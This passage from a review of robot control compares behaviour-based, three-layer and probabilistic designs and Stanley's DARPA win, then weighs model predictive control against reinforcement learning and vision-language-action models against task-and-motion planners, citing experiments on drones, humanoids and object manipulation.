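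He had proposed that behaviours communicate through the world, as Herbert's wheels and arm did. Hartley and Pipitone seldom found this useful, because very similar situations can require different actions. For example, a robot standing at a desk with an empty hand needs some memory to tell whether it has just arrived or has just put down a can it was supposed to deliver.

Memory also helps when a sensor fails. A smooth wall can reflect sonar away from the robot, so the wall seems to disappear. Gat observed that the robot might do well to remember that a wall was there a moment ago and conclude that it probably still is.

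Many critics thought Brooks was against all representation. The historical review *Intelligence without Representation*, named after one of his papers, quotes his reply that this criticism was "invalid". He rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but he accepted partial models of the world. His group's robot Toto, for example, had a map. When Toto detected a new landmark, such as a corridor, an unused group of state machines came to represent it and formed links to its neighbours. To send Toto somewhere, a person pressed a button. A signal then spread from the destination through the links and guided Toto from one landmark to the next.

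Toto is good evidence that a robot can find its way without a central planner. It is weaker evidence for other tasks, because in navigation the links between places already resemble the solution. The review also quotes the philosopher Andy Clark, who expected internal models to become more common as tasks involved things that are distant, abstract or non-existent. For example, a robot cannot look around the room to decide which of two parcels to deliver tomorrow.

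### Three-layer architectures

At about the same time, at least three research groups independently arrived at similar designs that combined reactive control with planning. Gat describes the three parts, which run simultaneously:

| Part | What it does | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Runs fast loops between sensors and motors, such as following a wall | As little as possible |
| Sequencer | Chooses which loop to run, and responds when one fails | A record of what has happened |
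| Deliberator | Runs slow computations, such as a search for a route | Predictions about the future |

The robot can keep avoiding obstacles while the deliberator searches for a plan. Each control loop should detect its own failure so that the sequencer can try something else, because Gat considered it impossible to write loops that never fail on a real robot.

Gat's example is Alfred, a cylindrical robot with twelve sonars that had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it in a 1993 contest. Alfred had a map of the maze but not its starting position. The controller found a wall and followed it, while the sequencer recorded each turn. After every turn, the deliberator checked whether the sequence matched only one place on the map. That match gave Alfred's position, and the deliberator could then plan routes by trying every possibility because the maze was small.

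Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although it could not recognise a coffeepot, so people had to tell it when one was nearby. One person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days, and the basic behaviours took fewer than 200 lines. The planner was trivial by the standards of AI research, and Gat regarded this as the design's main attraction. A simple search was enough because the other layers dealt with unreliable sensors and unexpected obstacles.

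The planner was not always in charge in these designs, although researchers often describe them as a planner on top of a reactive system. In some versions, the planner produced a plan for the sequencer to carry out. In Gat's version, the sequencer queried the planner as needed. Gat concluded that researchers had wasted effort on two extreme positions, and that planning is not sufficient for intelligent behaviour in the world, but it does not follow that planning is unnecessary.

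### Probabilities in place of facts

A three-layer design does not specify how far a robot should trust its sensors. Shakey treated every reading as true, and Allen effectively did too, because it moved away from any echo. A probabilistic robot represents its uncertainty by storing a probability for each possible state of the world. These probabilities are called its belief, and the robot updates them whenever it senses something or acts. The general method for doing this is the Bayes filter.

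University of Washington's *Probabilistic Robotics*, a set of course slides, illustrates it with a door. At the start, the robot considers the door equally likely to be open or closed, so P(open) = 0.5. Its sensor is poor. It reports "open" with probability 0.6 if the door is open, and with probability 0.3 if the door is closed. Suppose that it reports "open". Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

P(open | reading) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67

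The top line is the probability that the door is open and the sensor reports "open". The bottom line adds the probability of getting the same report from a closed door. If the sensor reports "open" again, the robot repeats the calculation with 0.67 as its starting belief:

(0.6 × 0.67) / (0.6 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.33) ≈ 0.8

An "open" report is twice as likely when the door is open as when it is closed, so each one doubles the odds that the door is open, from 1:1 to 2:1 and then 4:1. A "closed" report would lower them. The robot can therefore combine many poor readings into a reliable estimate without storing the old ones, because its current belief summarises them.

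The calculation assumes that the errors in different readings are independent once the state of the door is given. But a shadow that fools the sensor once will probably fool it again a moment later, so the second reading adds almost no information. In an example from the slides, a robot is 99% sure which of two places it is in, but it keeps getting a reading that is slightly more likely in the other place, with a probability of 0.09 against 0.07. After 19 such readings, the filter gives the other place the higher probability. This is justified if the readings are independent, but not if the robot is standing still and measuring the same misplaced chair 19 times.

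Actions change the belief too. Suppose the robot pushes the door, and a push opens a closed door 80% of the time and leaves an open door open. If the robot's belief that the door is open was 0.8 before the push, it is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 afterwards. STRIPS would have added "open" to its model as if the push were certain to work.

A robot that uses probabilities can also choose between a quick route that may be blocked and a slower one that is certainly clear, which STRIPS could not do. Suppose the route through the door takes one minute if the door is open and ten if the robot has to turn back, while the other route always takes five. If the probability that the door is open is 0.8, the route through it takes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 minutes on average, so the robot should take it. If the probability is 0.5, the average is 5.5 minutes, and the robot should take the other route.

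A door has only two states, but a robot's position can vary continuously. A Kalman filter represents the belief about that position as a bell curve, with its center as the best estimate and its width as the uncertainty. It is well suited to tracking a robot whose position is roughly known. A particle filter uses many guesses spread over the map. It keeps more of the guesses that match the sensor readings and fewer of the others, so it can locate a robot whose starting position is unknown.

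These beliefs are still explicit, since a person can read 0.8 as the probability that the door is open. But somebody has to supply the sensor's error rates, and the natural way to find them is to collect data.

### The Grand Challenges and Stanley

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held two races for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. In March 2004, 15 robots attempted a 142-mile course for a prize of $1 million. The best covered 7.3 miles, according to Thrun's *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge*. In October 2005, 23 robots started on a different course of 132 miles, and five finished. Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg converted by a team led by Stanford University, finished in 6 hours and 54 minutes and won the $2 million prize.

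DARPA made the task easier by giving each team, two hours before the start, a list of 2,935 points along the route, with the width of the course and the speed limits. The robots only had to find the road and avoid obstacles, not choose a route. In *Stanley*, Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) compare their software to a three-layer architecture without the long-term symbolic planner.

Stanley's team used data to improve how the car detected obstacles. Five lasers on the roof scanned the ground ahead, and the program looked for neighbouring points that differed in height by more than a threshold, such as 15 centimetres. But an error of less than half a degree in the car's estimated tilt could make flat ground look like a wall. On test data, this method marked 12.6% of the drivable ground as an obstacle. The team noticed that the errors grew with the time between scans, so they wrote a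 probabilistic test that gave less weight to height differences between scans taken further apart in time.

This test had several adjustable numbers, including the height threshold and the assumed size of the errors. To get training data, a person drove the car over clear ground, and the program labelled the strip under the car as drivable and the strips on both sides as obstacles. Many of the obstacle labels were wrong, because the ground beside a desert road is often flat, but they were good enough for tuning. The program then changed one number at a time and kept each change that made the map agree better with the labels. Together, the probabilistic test and the tuned numbers reduced false alarms from 12.6% to 0.002% on separate test data.

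Stanley also learned during the race. Its lasers could reliably detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which was enough for 25 miles per hour, but the team thought Stanley would need to reach 35. A camera could see further, but the colour of the road changed with the surface and the light. So the program learned the colours of a patch of ground that the lasers had found drivable, and looked for similar colours further away. In a test, it adapted from pavement to grass in less than a second. The team used the camera only to set the speed, because a change of colour does not always mean an obstacle. The team estimates that without the camera Stanley would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes, possibly losing to Sandstorm, a robot from Carnegie Mellon University.

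On rough ground, the car slowed after a jolt and then gradually sped up again. The team wrote this rule by hand and chose its two parameters, the largest acceptable jolt and the rate of recovery, to match recordings of a human driver.

The rest of the driving system was mostly engineered. A Kalman filter combined satellite positioning, motion sensors and wheel measurements to estimate the car's position, speed and orientation 100 times a second. Ten times a second, a search program compared possible paths, from gentle nudges to sharp swerves, and chose the one with the lowest cost. The cost rose if a path hit an obstacle, left the course or strayed from the centre of the road. A formula then set the angle of the front wheels:

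δ = ψ + arctan(k × x / u)

ψ is the angle between the car and the path, x is the car's sideways distance from the path, u is its speed, and k sets how strongly the car corrects its sideways error. If k is 1 and the car is parallel to the path but one metre to the side, the formula gives a steering angle of about 11 degrees at 5 metres per second and about 4 degrees at 15. Thrun and colleagues showed mathematically that the sideways error shrinks towards zero in a simplified model of the car, and they added corrections for delays and tyre slip. Unlike later researchers who built RL controllers, they did not train a policy to steer.

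The team attributes Stanley's robustness to machine learning and extensive testing. The figures for false alarms and finishing time support the claim about learning, and reliability also improved markedly during testing. In December 2004, a person had to intervene about once a mile. By July 2005, it was once every 20 miles, and Stanley drove the last 418 miles before the qualifying event without a serious failure. During the race, however, the laser data stalled 17 times, for up to 1.1 seconds. The delays put nonexistent obstacles on the map, and Stanley swerved noticeably four times, once onto the bank beside the road.

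Stanley's software could not distinguish tall grass from rocks or drive in traffic. The race did not require driving in traffic, because officials stopped the slower robot whenever another needed to overtake. DARPA added moving traffic in its next contest, the Urban Challenge of 2007.

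## Do learned controllers move robots better than engineered ones?

Stanley's steering formula only had to keep a four-wheeled car close to a path. A walking robot or a racing drone is harder to control, because it has to coordinate many forces at once and can fall or crash within a second. Engineers usually control such machines with either model predictive control (MPC) or a policy trained by RL in a simulator. RL controllers have won several direct comparisons since 2023, mainly because they handle effects that MPC's equations leave out better than MPC does. In drone racing, better-engineered MPC has since matched RL, and some recent controllers use both methods.

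### How model predictive control works

An MPC controller plans a short stretch of motion, carries out only the start of the plan, and then plans again from the robot's new state. Each time, it searches for the commands u₀, u₁, … that

minimise c(x₀, u₀) + c(x₁, u₁) + … + c(x_N)

while obeying x_{k+1} = x_k + Δt × f(x_k, u_k)

The robot's state at step k, including its position and speed, is x_k, and c is a cost that the designer wants to keep low, such as the distance from a planned path. The function f uses the equations of physics to predict how fast the state will change under a given command, and Δt is the length of a step. The designer can also set limits on quantities such as a motor's force.

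Replanning can correct a controller's errors only while the machine has some power in reserve. Suppose a cart rolling at 1 metre per second has to stop at a mark half a metre ahead. The controller calculates that it should brake at 1 metre per second squared. If the wheels slip, the cart may still be going at full speed a tenth of a second later, with only 0.4 metres left. The controller replans and calculates that it should now brake at 1.25 metres per second squared. If the brakes can deliver at most 1.2, no plan will stop the cart in time.

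In *Residual MPC*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a controller of this kind for the MIT Humanoid, a 25-kilogram robot with arms and legs. It plans 12 steps ahead and replans 100 times a second. It penalizes plans in which the robot departs from its target speed or height. One constraint keeps the feet from slipping by limiting how hard they push sideways. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, a foot that presses down with 200 newtons may push sideways with at most 120. The designers also decided in advance when each foot should touch the ground in each 0.8-second cycle.

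Engineers like MPC because they can inspect the predicted motion to see which limit or cost term produced a strange movement. They can also change a limit without retraining anything. The main difficulty is computing the plan quickly enough. To get an answer in a hundredth of a second, Jeon and colleagues left out the dynamics of the individual joints and any check that the legs would not hit each other. The plan also depends on the equations being right, so if the ground is higher than expected, the foot lands early and the rest of the plan no longer matches the robot's actual motion.

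### Training a controller in simulation

An RL controller does its optimisation before the robot moves. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, trained one to fly a drone through a series of gates as fast as possible. The network received the drone's velocity and orientation and the positions of the corners of the next two gates. It returned four numbers, the total thrust and the rate of rotation about each of three axes. At each step it earned a reward:

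r = previous distance to the gate − new distance to the gate − 0.01 × rate of rotation

A drone that moved from 10 metres to 9.8 metres from the gate while turning at 5 radians per second would earn 0.2 points for the progress and lose 0.05 for the turning, for a reward of 0.15. A drone lost 10 points for crashing and earned 10 for finishing the race. The simulator ran hundreds of drones at once. After each batch of flights, the training program adjusted the network's weights to make the actions that had led to high rewards more likely. At first, nearly every drone crashed early, so the team started them at points all around the track to give the network practice at every gate.

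Researchers call this method "model-free" because the training program never uses the equations of motion. The simulator does use them, though, so people still have to write down the physics. They can make the simulator more detailed than the model an MPC controller could use, because the simulator doesn't have to produce an answer while the robot is moving.

No simulator matches the real world exactly, and a network may learn to exploit the simulator's errors. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the physics from one simulated run to the next. Song and colleagues varied the air drag and the thrust that a given command produced. For a walking robot, a team might vary the friction of the floor and the weight of the limbs, add noise to the sensors and push the robot at random. A policy that relies on one value will then score badly, so training favours actions that work across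 the range.

Song and colleagues also measured their real drone carefully and included its delays in the simulation. A faster conventional controller on the drone carried out the network's thrust and rotation commands, so the learned part still had an engineered layer below it. They then flew the policy on the real drone without further training, which roboticists call zero-shot transfer.

### The drone-racing experiment

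The experiment compared this policy with two MPC methods. Trajectory tracking spends hours computing the fastest possible flight, with an exact position for every moment, and then uses MPC to follow it. Contouring control also follows a path, but its MPC controller sets the speed during the flight.

The researchers designed all three controllers with the same simple, or nominal, model of the drone. They tested each controller in simulation from 50 random starting positions, first with the nominal model and then with a more realistic one that included detailed propeller aerodynamics. Finally, they flew the real drone. The table gives the success rate and, where there is one, the average lap time.

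| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 44%, 4.92 s | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
| Realistic model | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Real drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

Trajectory tracking was the fastest method when it worked, but the fastest possible flight uses all the available thrust, so the drone has none left to correct an error. Even the nominal tests included a 40-millisecond delay and random changes in thrust and drag, which were enough to make most of the flights fail.

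MPC can fly a real drone, despite the zeros in the table. Earlier researchers had completed every lap with trajectory tracking by restricting the thrust, but each lap took 6.12 seconds. A manually tuned contouring controller had averaged 5.8 seconds. RL's advantage was that it could usually keep the drone under control close to the limit of its power.

The team then asked whether RL had won because it is a better optimiser or because it had a better goal. They ruled out the first explanation by training an RL policy to follow the precomputed trajectory with exactly the same objective as MPC. On average, the policy followed the trajectory less closely than MPC on both the nominal and the realistic model. Both controllers reached the best lap time on the nominal model and failed on the realistic one.

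To test the other explanation, they used the same RL algorithm to train one policy to follow the trajectory and another to make progress towards the gates, both without domain randomisation. On the realistic model, the trajectory policy failed and the gate-progress policy passed every gate. The policies differed only in their goal, so that must have caused the different results.

The reason is that a trajectory specifies where the drone should be at each moment. If a weak battery makes the drone late, the tracking controller still steers towards the scheduled position, which may mean cutting a corner and hitting a gate. A policy rewarded for progress can choose a different line from wherever the drone is. The policy also learned to assign lower value to positions near the edge of a gate than to those with some room to spare. Standard MPC methods could not use this reward because they need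 a smoother cost function, whereas RL could optimise the actual task. Domain randomisation may also have helped in the real flights, which did not separate its effect from that of the goal.

With a more powerful drone, an RL policy reached 108 kilometres per hour and beat three champion human pilots in time trials. Unlike the pilots, it had near-perfect measurements of the drone's position from 36 cameras around the arena, and it reacted with less delay than a person.

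### A better MPC controller

Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024), a group that included two of the same researchers, then improved contouring control in *MPCC++*. They replaced the strict path with a tunnel through the gates, inside which the controller could calculate its own line. They also corrected the drone's equations with aerodynamic data from real flights, and used an optimisation program to set the controller's eight tuning parameters over 600 simulated trials.

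The new controller completed all ten of its real test flights, each three laps long, averaging 5.38 seconds a lap. For RL, the paper lists 5.35 seconds a lap and an 85% success rate, the same figures that Song and colleagues had reported. The older contouring controller succeeded in only 59% of its flights even after the same automatic tuning, so the tunnel and the corrected equations probably mattered more than the tuning.

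This result supports Song and colleagues' explanation, because MPC improved when its designers gave it a less restrictive goal. It also weakens any general claim that RL makes drones more reliable. But the new MPC controller relied on flight data from the same track, and Krinner and colleagues say it took considerably more engineering than RL. They had to handle delays and times when the solver found no solution. Both papers used the same track and the same kind of camera system, so their results are weak evidence about flying outdoors, where a drone has to estimate its own position.

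### DeepMind's soccer robot

In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained a small humanoid with 20 motorised joints to play one-against-one soccer. They first trained two policies in simulation, one for getting up from the ground and one for scoring against an untrained opponent. They then trained a single policy to reproduce both skills and to play against earlier copies of itself. When they tried to train everything at once, the robot either learned to roll along the ground or stayed upright without learning to score.

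The team compared the policy on the real robot with ready-made controllers for the same model:

| Skill | Scripted controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| Turning speed | 0.71 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s |
| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s |
| Ball speed after a standing kick | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s |

The scripted controllers were a weak baseline. They ran open-loop, playing back a fixed pattern of joint movements without using sensors to correct it. The researchers tuned the walking pattern on the real robot, but a robot that can't react to a wobble has to walk cautiously. A better comparison is an earlier project that optimised the kind of controller used by leading teams in the RoboCup robot soccer competition. That controller reached 0.45 metres per second, although only in a simulator with unrealistically strong motors. The learned policy was about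 a quarter faster than that, whereas it was nearly three times as fast as the scripted walk.

The policy's gait also varied slightly from step to step, unlike the scripted one. Haarnoja and colleagues treated each posture as a point in a 20-dimensional space, with one dimension for each joint angle, so that a movement became a path. They then compressed these paths into three dimensions. The scripted walk formed a closed ring because every step repeated the last, while the learned walk formed spirals, with separate shapes for fast running and slow walking.

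In a compressed picture of the robot's movements during full matches, the different gaits filled a dense, ball-shaped region. Getting up varied much less, perhaps because training had steered the policy towards an engineered, scripted way of doing it. The picture is only approximate, but other tests showed the same flexibility. The robot took about 30 short steps to approach an opponent that had the ball, and about 20 longer ones when the opponent was out of the way. These results don't show whether people find such movement lifelike.

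The researchers also measured how much worse the policy performed on hardware than in simulation. When it had to get up and score within ten seconds, it succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation and 29 of 50 on the real robot. It got up and kicked the ball every time, so the misses came from poor aim. As in the drone experiment, the policy depended on motion capture to locate the players and the ball.

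### Full-sized humanoids

The best-known engineered humanoid was Boston Dynamics' Atlas. People designed the motions for its parkour and dance routines in advance, and an MPC system adjusted them as the robot moved. In February 2025, Boston Dynamics (2025) announced a partnership with the Robotics and AI Institute (RAI Institute) to train the electric version of Atlas with RL, and described the transfer from simulation to hardware as one of the hardest parts. A month later, RAI Institute's *Reinforcement Learning Accelerates Humanoid Behavior Production* (2025) showed Atlas performing manoeuvres that each took about 150 million simulator runs to learn.

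*ZEST* (Sleiman, Li et al., 2026) describes how the two organisations train such policies. They record a person with motion capture or a phone camera, fit the movement to the robot's body, and reward a policy for reproducing it in simulation. For difficult motions, the simulator also applies an artificial supporting force to the robot's body and gradually removes it. Training one skill takes about ten hours on a single graphics processor. The real Atlas, which weighs about 100 kilograms, has used these policies to jog, crawl, cartwheel and breakdance.

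The same paper contains one of the best comparisons of MPC and RL on a humanoid, because the opponent was Boston Dynamics' own MPC system instead of a simple script. The test took place in simulation. A single RL policy, trained on all the Atlas motions, had to follow six of them, and the researchers measured the average error in the joint angles. In degrees, the results were:

| Motion | MPC | RL |
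|---|---|---|
| Walk | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Jog | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| Cartwheel | 13.6 | 5.0 |
| Handstand | Failed | 8.4 |
| Roll on all fours | Failed | 4.9 |
| Dance | Failed | 5.5 |

MPC was slightly more accurate than the RL policy at walking, where the robot stays well within its limits and it is easy to tell when each foot touches the ground. It did worse when the contacts were complicated or unclear. The MPC system needs a schedule of which hands and feet touch the ground and when, whereas the RL policy needs none because it discovers useful contacts during training. In the dance, which came from a video, the feet seemed to slide and the schedule was wrong. The researchers left out crawling and forward rolls because the MPC system cannot use contacts with the knees, forearms or torso.

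Sleiman and colleagues measured the limits of the policies' robustness on a smaller humanoid, the Unitree G1. During training, the robot's starting distance from a box varied by up to 10 centimetres in either direction. The robot always climbed the box when it started within that range and a similar range of angles, but it sometimes failed outside them. It also coped with one box 15 centimetres lower than any in its training. However, the robot couldn't see the box, and the method assumes a flat floor that isn't slippery. The team did not test motions missing from the training data.

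The robot company Figure has also replaced an engineered controller with a learned one. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a neural network called System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. It keeps the robot balanced by sending commands to its joints 1,000 times a second, while two other networks decide what to do and where the body should go. System 0 learned from more than 1,000 hours of human motion and from over 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel with randomised physics. The line count suggests how much engineering work the network replaced, but Figure gives no error rates, so the count is not evidence that the robot now falls less often.

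A humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, faster than any human has, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). The best time a year earlier was over 20 seconds. The article does not identify the method that controlled the robot, and better motors and legs may explain much of the improvement, so the record doesn't show whether MPC or RL works better. Running is also simpler than handling objects because "the floor doesn't do anything," as one robotics executive told the newsletter.

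The evidence from four-legged robots is mixed. *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Legged Robot* (Akki and Chen, 2025) compared model predictive control (MPC) with reinforcement learning (RL) on a simulated Unitree Go1. RL used less energy and handled ordinary disturbances better, but MPC recovered better from large ones, and the RL policy had trouble on terrain that wasn't in its training. An MPC controller can calculate a response to an unanticipated situation as long as its equations still hold, while an RL policy depends on what it learned in training.

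### Where MPC is still useful

Some engineers now run both methods at once. Jeon and colleagues added a learned correction to the force that MPC requested from each leg joint:

joint force = MPC's force + λ × the network's correction

λ sets how much influence the network has. The researchers trained the network in 2,048 simulations at once, each running MPC. The network's corrections mostly opposed MPC's forces, especially just before a foot landed, when a wrong guess about the ground matters most. In one simulated test at high speed, the robot's legs collided under MPC alone, but the combined controller kept the robot upright. The combined controller also crossed uneven ground on which MPC quickly failed.

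It also beat a network trained without MPC, which learned more slowly and tended to exploit flaws in the simulator with physically unrealistic movements. But Jeon and colleagues deliberately used few reward terms, whereas engineers who train a walking policy from scratch usually add many to discourage odd movements. The test shows that MPC can replace some of that reward design, but it doesn't show whether a carefully tuned RL policy would have done as well.

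MPC can also help train a learned policy. In *Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2026), an MPC controller guided a policy during training, updating its plan ten times a second. The resulting policies recovered from pushes better than an ordinary RL policy in every direction tested. *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) kept MPC running on the robot and used RL to improve it. This controller worked on real robots without domain randomisation, perhaps because it still used a physics model, though the tests were on flat ground.

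MPC by itself has also become easier to use, because engineers no longer have to write a special model and solver for each robot. *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025) built a controller from a standard optimisation method and a widely used physics simulator. It ran fast enough on real hardware to control a full-sized humanoid and a four-legged robot walking on two legs.

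Atlas still depends on MPC when it learns to handle objects. Boston Dynamics collects demonstrations from an operator who wears a virtual-reality headset and moves the robot's hands and feet by moving their own. The operator can't feel whether Atlas is about to fall, so MPC keeps it balanced and stops its limbs from colliding. The company then trains a network on the recordings. The network sends target positions for the hands, feet and torso through the same interface as the operator, so MPC apparently still works out how Atlas can reach them without falling.

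## Do learned policies or planners handle objects more reliably?

In direct comparisons from 2026, robots that used a planner rearranged rigid objects on a table more reliably than robots that ran a vision-language-action model (VLA) alone, especially when the job took several steps. VLAs can do work that those planners cannot, such as folding towels and making beds in homes the robot has never entered. The planners also relied on trained networks to recognise and locate objects and, in one experiment, to move the arm.

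### How a VLA turns an instruction into motion

A VLA usually starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. Engineers add a part that outputs movements, then train the combined network on recordings of robots doing tasks.

π0.5-DROID is a version of π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. As Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TiPToP*, describe it, the model had further training on 350 hours of demonstrations from DROID, a standard set-up of robot arm and cameras. Fifteen times a second, it takes in the written instruction, the positions of the joints and gripper, and pictures from two cameras, one of them on the robot's wrist. It outputs the next 15 actions, or about a second of movement. Each action gives a speed for every joint and tells the gripper to be open or closed.

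Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Is Not Right*, give the formula for the error that the simplest kind of imitation learning tries to reduce:

error = average of (predicted action − demonstrated action)²

This works badly when people do the same task in different ways. Suppose a mug is in the way, and half the demonstrators steer 5 centimetres to the left of it and half steer 5 centimetres to the right. A network that always goes left has a squared error of 0 on half the recordings and 100 on the rest, an average of 50. A network that goes straight ahead has an error of 25 on all of them, so training favours the straight path, which hits the mug.

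A diffusion policy avoids this averaging. During training, a program adds random noise to the demonstrated actions, and the network learns to remove it. On the robot, the network starts with pure noise and refines it over several rounds into a definite movement, which may pass the mug on either side. Physical Intelligence's models use a related method, flow matching.

Large networks can be too slow to react to every slip, so some companies pair them with faster ones. In Figure's *Helix*, a vision-language model interprets the scene and the instruction, then sends a list of numbers to a faster network that commands the robot 200 times a second. Nobody assigned meanings to those numbers, so an engineer can't read them the way they could read a STRIPS plan.

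### One instruction through TiPToP

TiPToP uses trained networks to get facts about ordinary objects, whereas Shakey needed painted blocks. It then uses task and motion planning (TAMP), which searches jointly for the actions to take and the exact movements to carry them out.

In Shen and colleagues' main example, the instruction was "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray". The table held two trays, two packets of peanut butter crackers and several similar snacks. A canned drink stood so close to the left packet that it blocked the gripper.

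The robot took one pair of pictures with a two-lens camera on its wrist. A network called FoundationStereo estimated the distance to each point in the scene. Such estimates rely on how far a point shifts between the two pictures:

distance = spacing of the lenses × focal length / shift

If the lenses are 6 centimetres apart and the focal length is 700 pixels, a point that shifts by 70 pixels is 60 centimetres away. Misjudging the shift by one pixel would change the calculated distance by almost 9 millimetres. Shen and colleagues found that errors of less than a centimetre in the arm's movement could make a grasp fail.

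Another network, M2T2, proposed grasps, each with a position and an angle for the gripper. Meanwhile Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a vision-language model from Google, labelled the objects and translated the instruction into a symbolic goal:

On(crackers_right, tray_right) and On(crackers_left, tray_left)

To do this, the model had to pick out the peanut butter crackers from the other snacks and interpret "each tray" as one packet per tray. A network then separated the objects by tracing their outlines. TiPToP wrapped the visible points of each object in a convex hull, the tightest shape with no hollows. The hull is quick to compute, but it fills in the inner curve of a banana.

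Like STRIPS, the next stage used a symbolic planner to list sequences of actions, but these plan skeletons left exact positions blank. One skeleton might be to move to the crackers, pick them up with grasp g, carry them to the tray and put them down at point p. The TAMP program, cuTAMP, filled in the blanks with a large batch of guesses, then adjusted all the guesses at once to remove collisions, unstable placements and positions the arm could not reach.

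Skeletons that picked up the left packet without first moving the can failed this test because the can blocked every workable grasp. The program then tried a longer skeleton that first moved the can elsewhere on the table, and this one worked. The program needed only a list of possible actions and the geometry of the scene, without a hand-written rule about moving drink cans.

Finally, a motion planner computed the path and timing, and a controller followed them to within 5 millimetres. The arm carried out the whole plan open-loop, without taking another picture. Shakey, by contrast, used PLANEX to check its plan after every step.

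### TiPToP against π0.5-DROID

Shen and colleagues tested each system in 165 trials across 28 scenes, with the same instructions and starting positions for both. TiPToP had no training data from the robot, although its component networks had been trained extensively elsewhere.

| Type of task | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: move one object | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Distractor: find the object among clutter | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
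| Semantic: interpret a phrase such as "largest toy" | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Multi-step | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| All | 98 of 165 (59%) | 55 of 165 (33%) |

TiPToP was also usually faster. In one scene with crackers and a tray, its successful runs took 14.9 seconds on average, including 7 seconds of perception and planning, compared with 32.2 seconds for π0.5-DROID, which often hovered over an object and retried the grasp.

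TiPToP beat the VLA by a wider margin in its developers' tests than in an outside team's. On the developers' arm, TiPToP succeeded in 28 of 40 trials and the VLA in 9. The outside team used a different arm and mostly different kinds of scene, and TiPToP succeeded in 42 of 75 trials and the VLA in 27. The outside team ran all the semantic scenes, so the result for those is fairly convincing. It ran only one multi-step scene, putting earphones in a cup, where the VLA succeeded three times and TiPToP once. The evidence that TiPToP is better at multi-step tasks therefore comes almost entirely from its developers and from simulation.

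π0.5-DROID was also a fairly weak opponent. Shen and colleagues ran TiPToP on MolmoSpaces, a set of simulated household tasks, for 9,000 episodes of picking up and placing objects. TiPToP succeeded in 46.1%, and π0.5-DROID had the lowest score on the list, at 13.6%. Another VLA, WALL-OSS-0.5, reached 41.3%. The best of the MolmoBot VLAs, which had trained on data from the same simulator, reached 60.1%. So a planner can beat VLAs on unfamiliar tasks, but a VLA with suitable training data can beat the planner.

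Some of TiPToP's failures had obvious causes. It never put a simulated banana in a bin because the convex hull gave the banana the wrong shape, while the VLA succeeded nine times out of ten. With a set of red cubes, the VLA beat TiPToP five to one because it could retry a grasp that slipped.

TiPToP failed 55 times in 173 separate trials, and its developers traced each failure to a part of the system. Bad grasps caused 31, wrong object shapes caused 13, and mistakes by the vision-language model caused six. Only five occurred because the planner didn't find a plan in time. A VLA's failures are much harder to diagnose because it has no separate parts to check.

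### The Towers of Hanoi experiment

Duggan and colleagues tested a hybrid in which a planner chose the steps and trained policies moved the arm. In a simulated Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the robot had to move a tower of blocks from the left platform to the right one, one block at a time, without placing a larger block on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n blocks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is seven for three blocks and 15 for four.

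The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves, none of them from a game of Hanoi. A person labeled the transitions between arrangements of blocks, and a logic solver used the labeled transitions to infer a set of actions with preconditions and effects. A standard planner could then find the sequence of moves. A trained detector located the blocks in the camera images, and diffusion policies carried out the actions.

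The VLA was π0, the predecessor of π0.5. The researchers fine-tuned it on 300 demonstrations, half of which were full games with three blocks. One version received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi". A planner-guided version received a correct command for each step, such as picking up the blue block.

| Measure | Hybrid | VLA alone | Planner-guided VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
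| Three-block game | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four-block game | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |

Fine-tuning the VLA used about 19 kilowatt-hours of electricity and took more than 40 hours, while the hybrid needed about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour and 34 minutes. The VLA's figure excludes the energy used for π0's original training. The hybrid also used about a tenth as much energy as the VLA to play a three-block game, because it could run without a graphics processor.

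The task suited the hybrid because Hanoi has exact rules and only a few objects, and everything that matters is in view of the camera, which is rarely true in a kitchen. The labelled transitions also gave the hybrid information about how the moves fit together, whereas the VLA had to infer the rules from the movements. The VLA had advantages too, since it had six times as many demonstrations and had already seen the three-block game.

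π0 was also a small open model, with a vision-language part of about two billion weights, and the researchers kept the default training settings. One of those settings was meant for a different kind of action data, although they report that turning it off did not change the overall pattern. A larger model might well have planned better. When Duggan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to plan the game from pictures, it produced an optimal plan in 84% of 50 attempts, while two small open models never produced a valid one.

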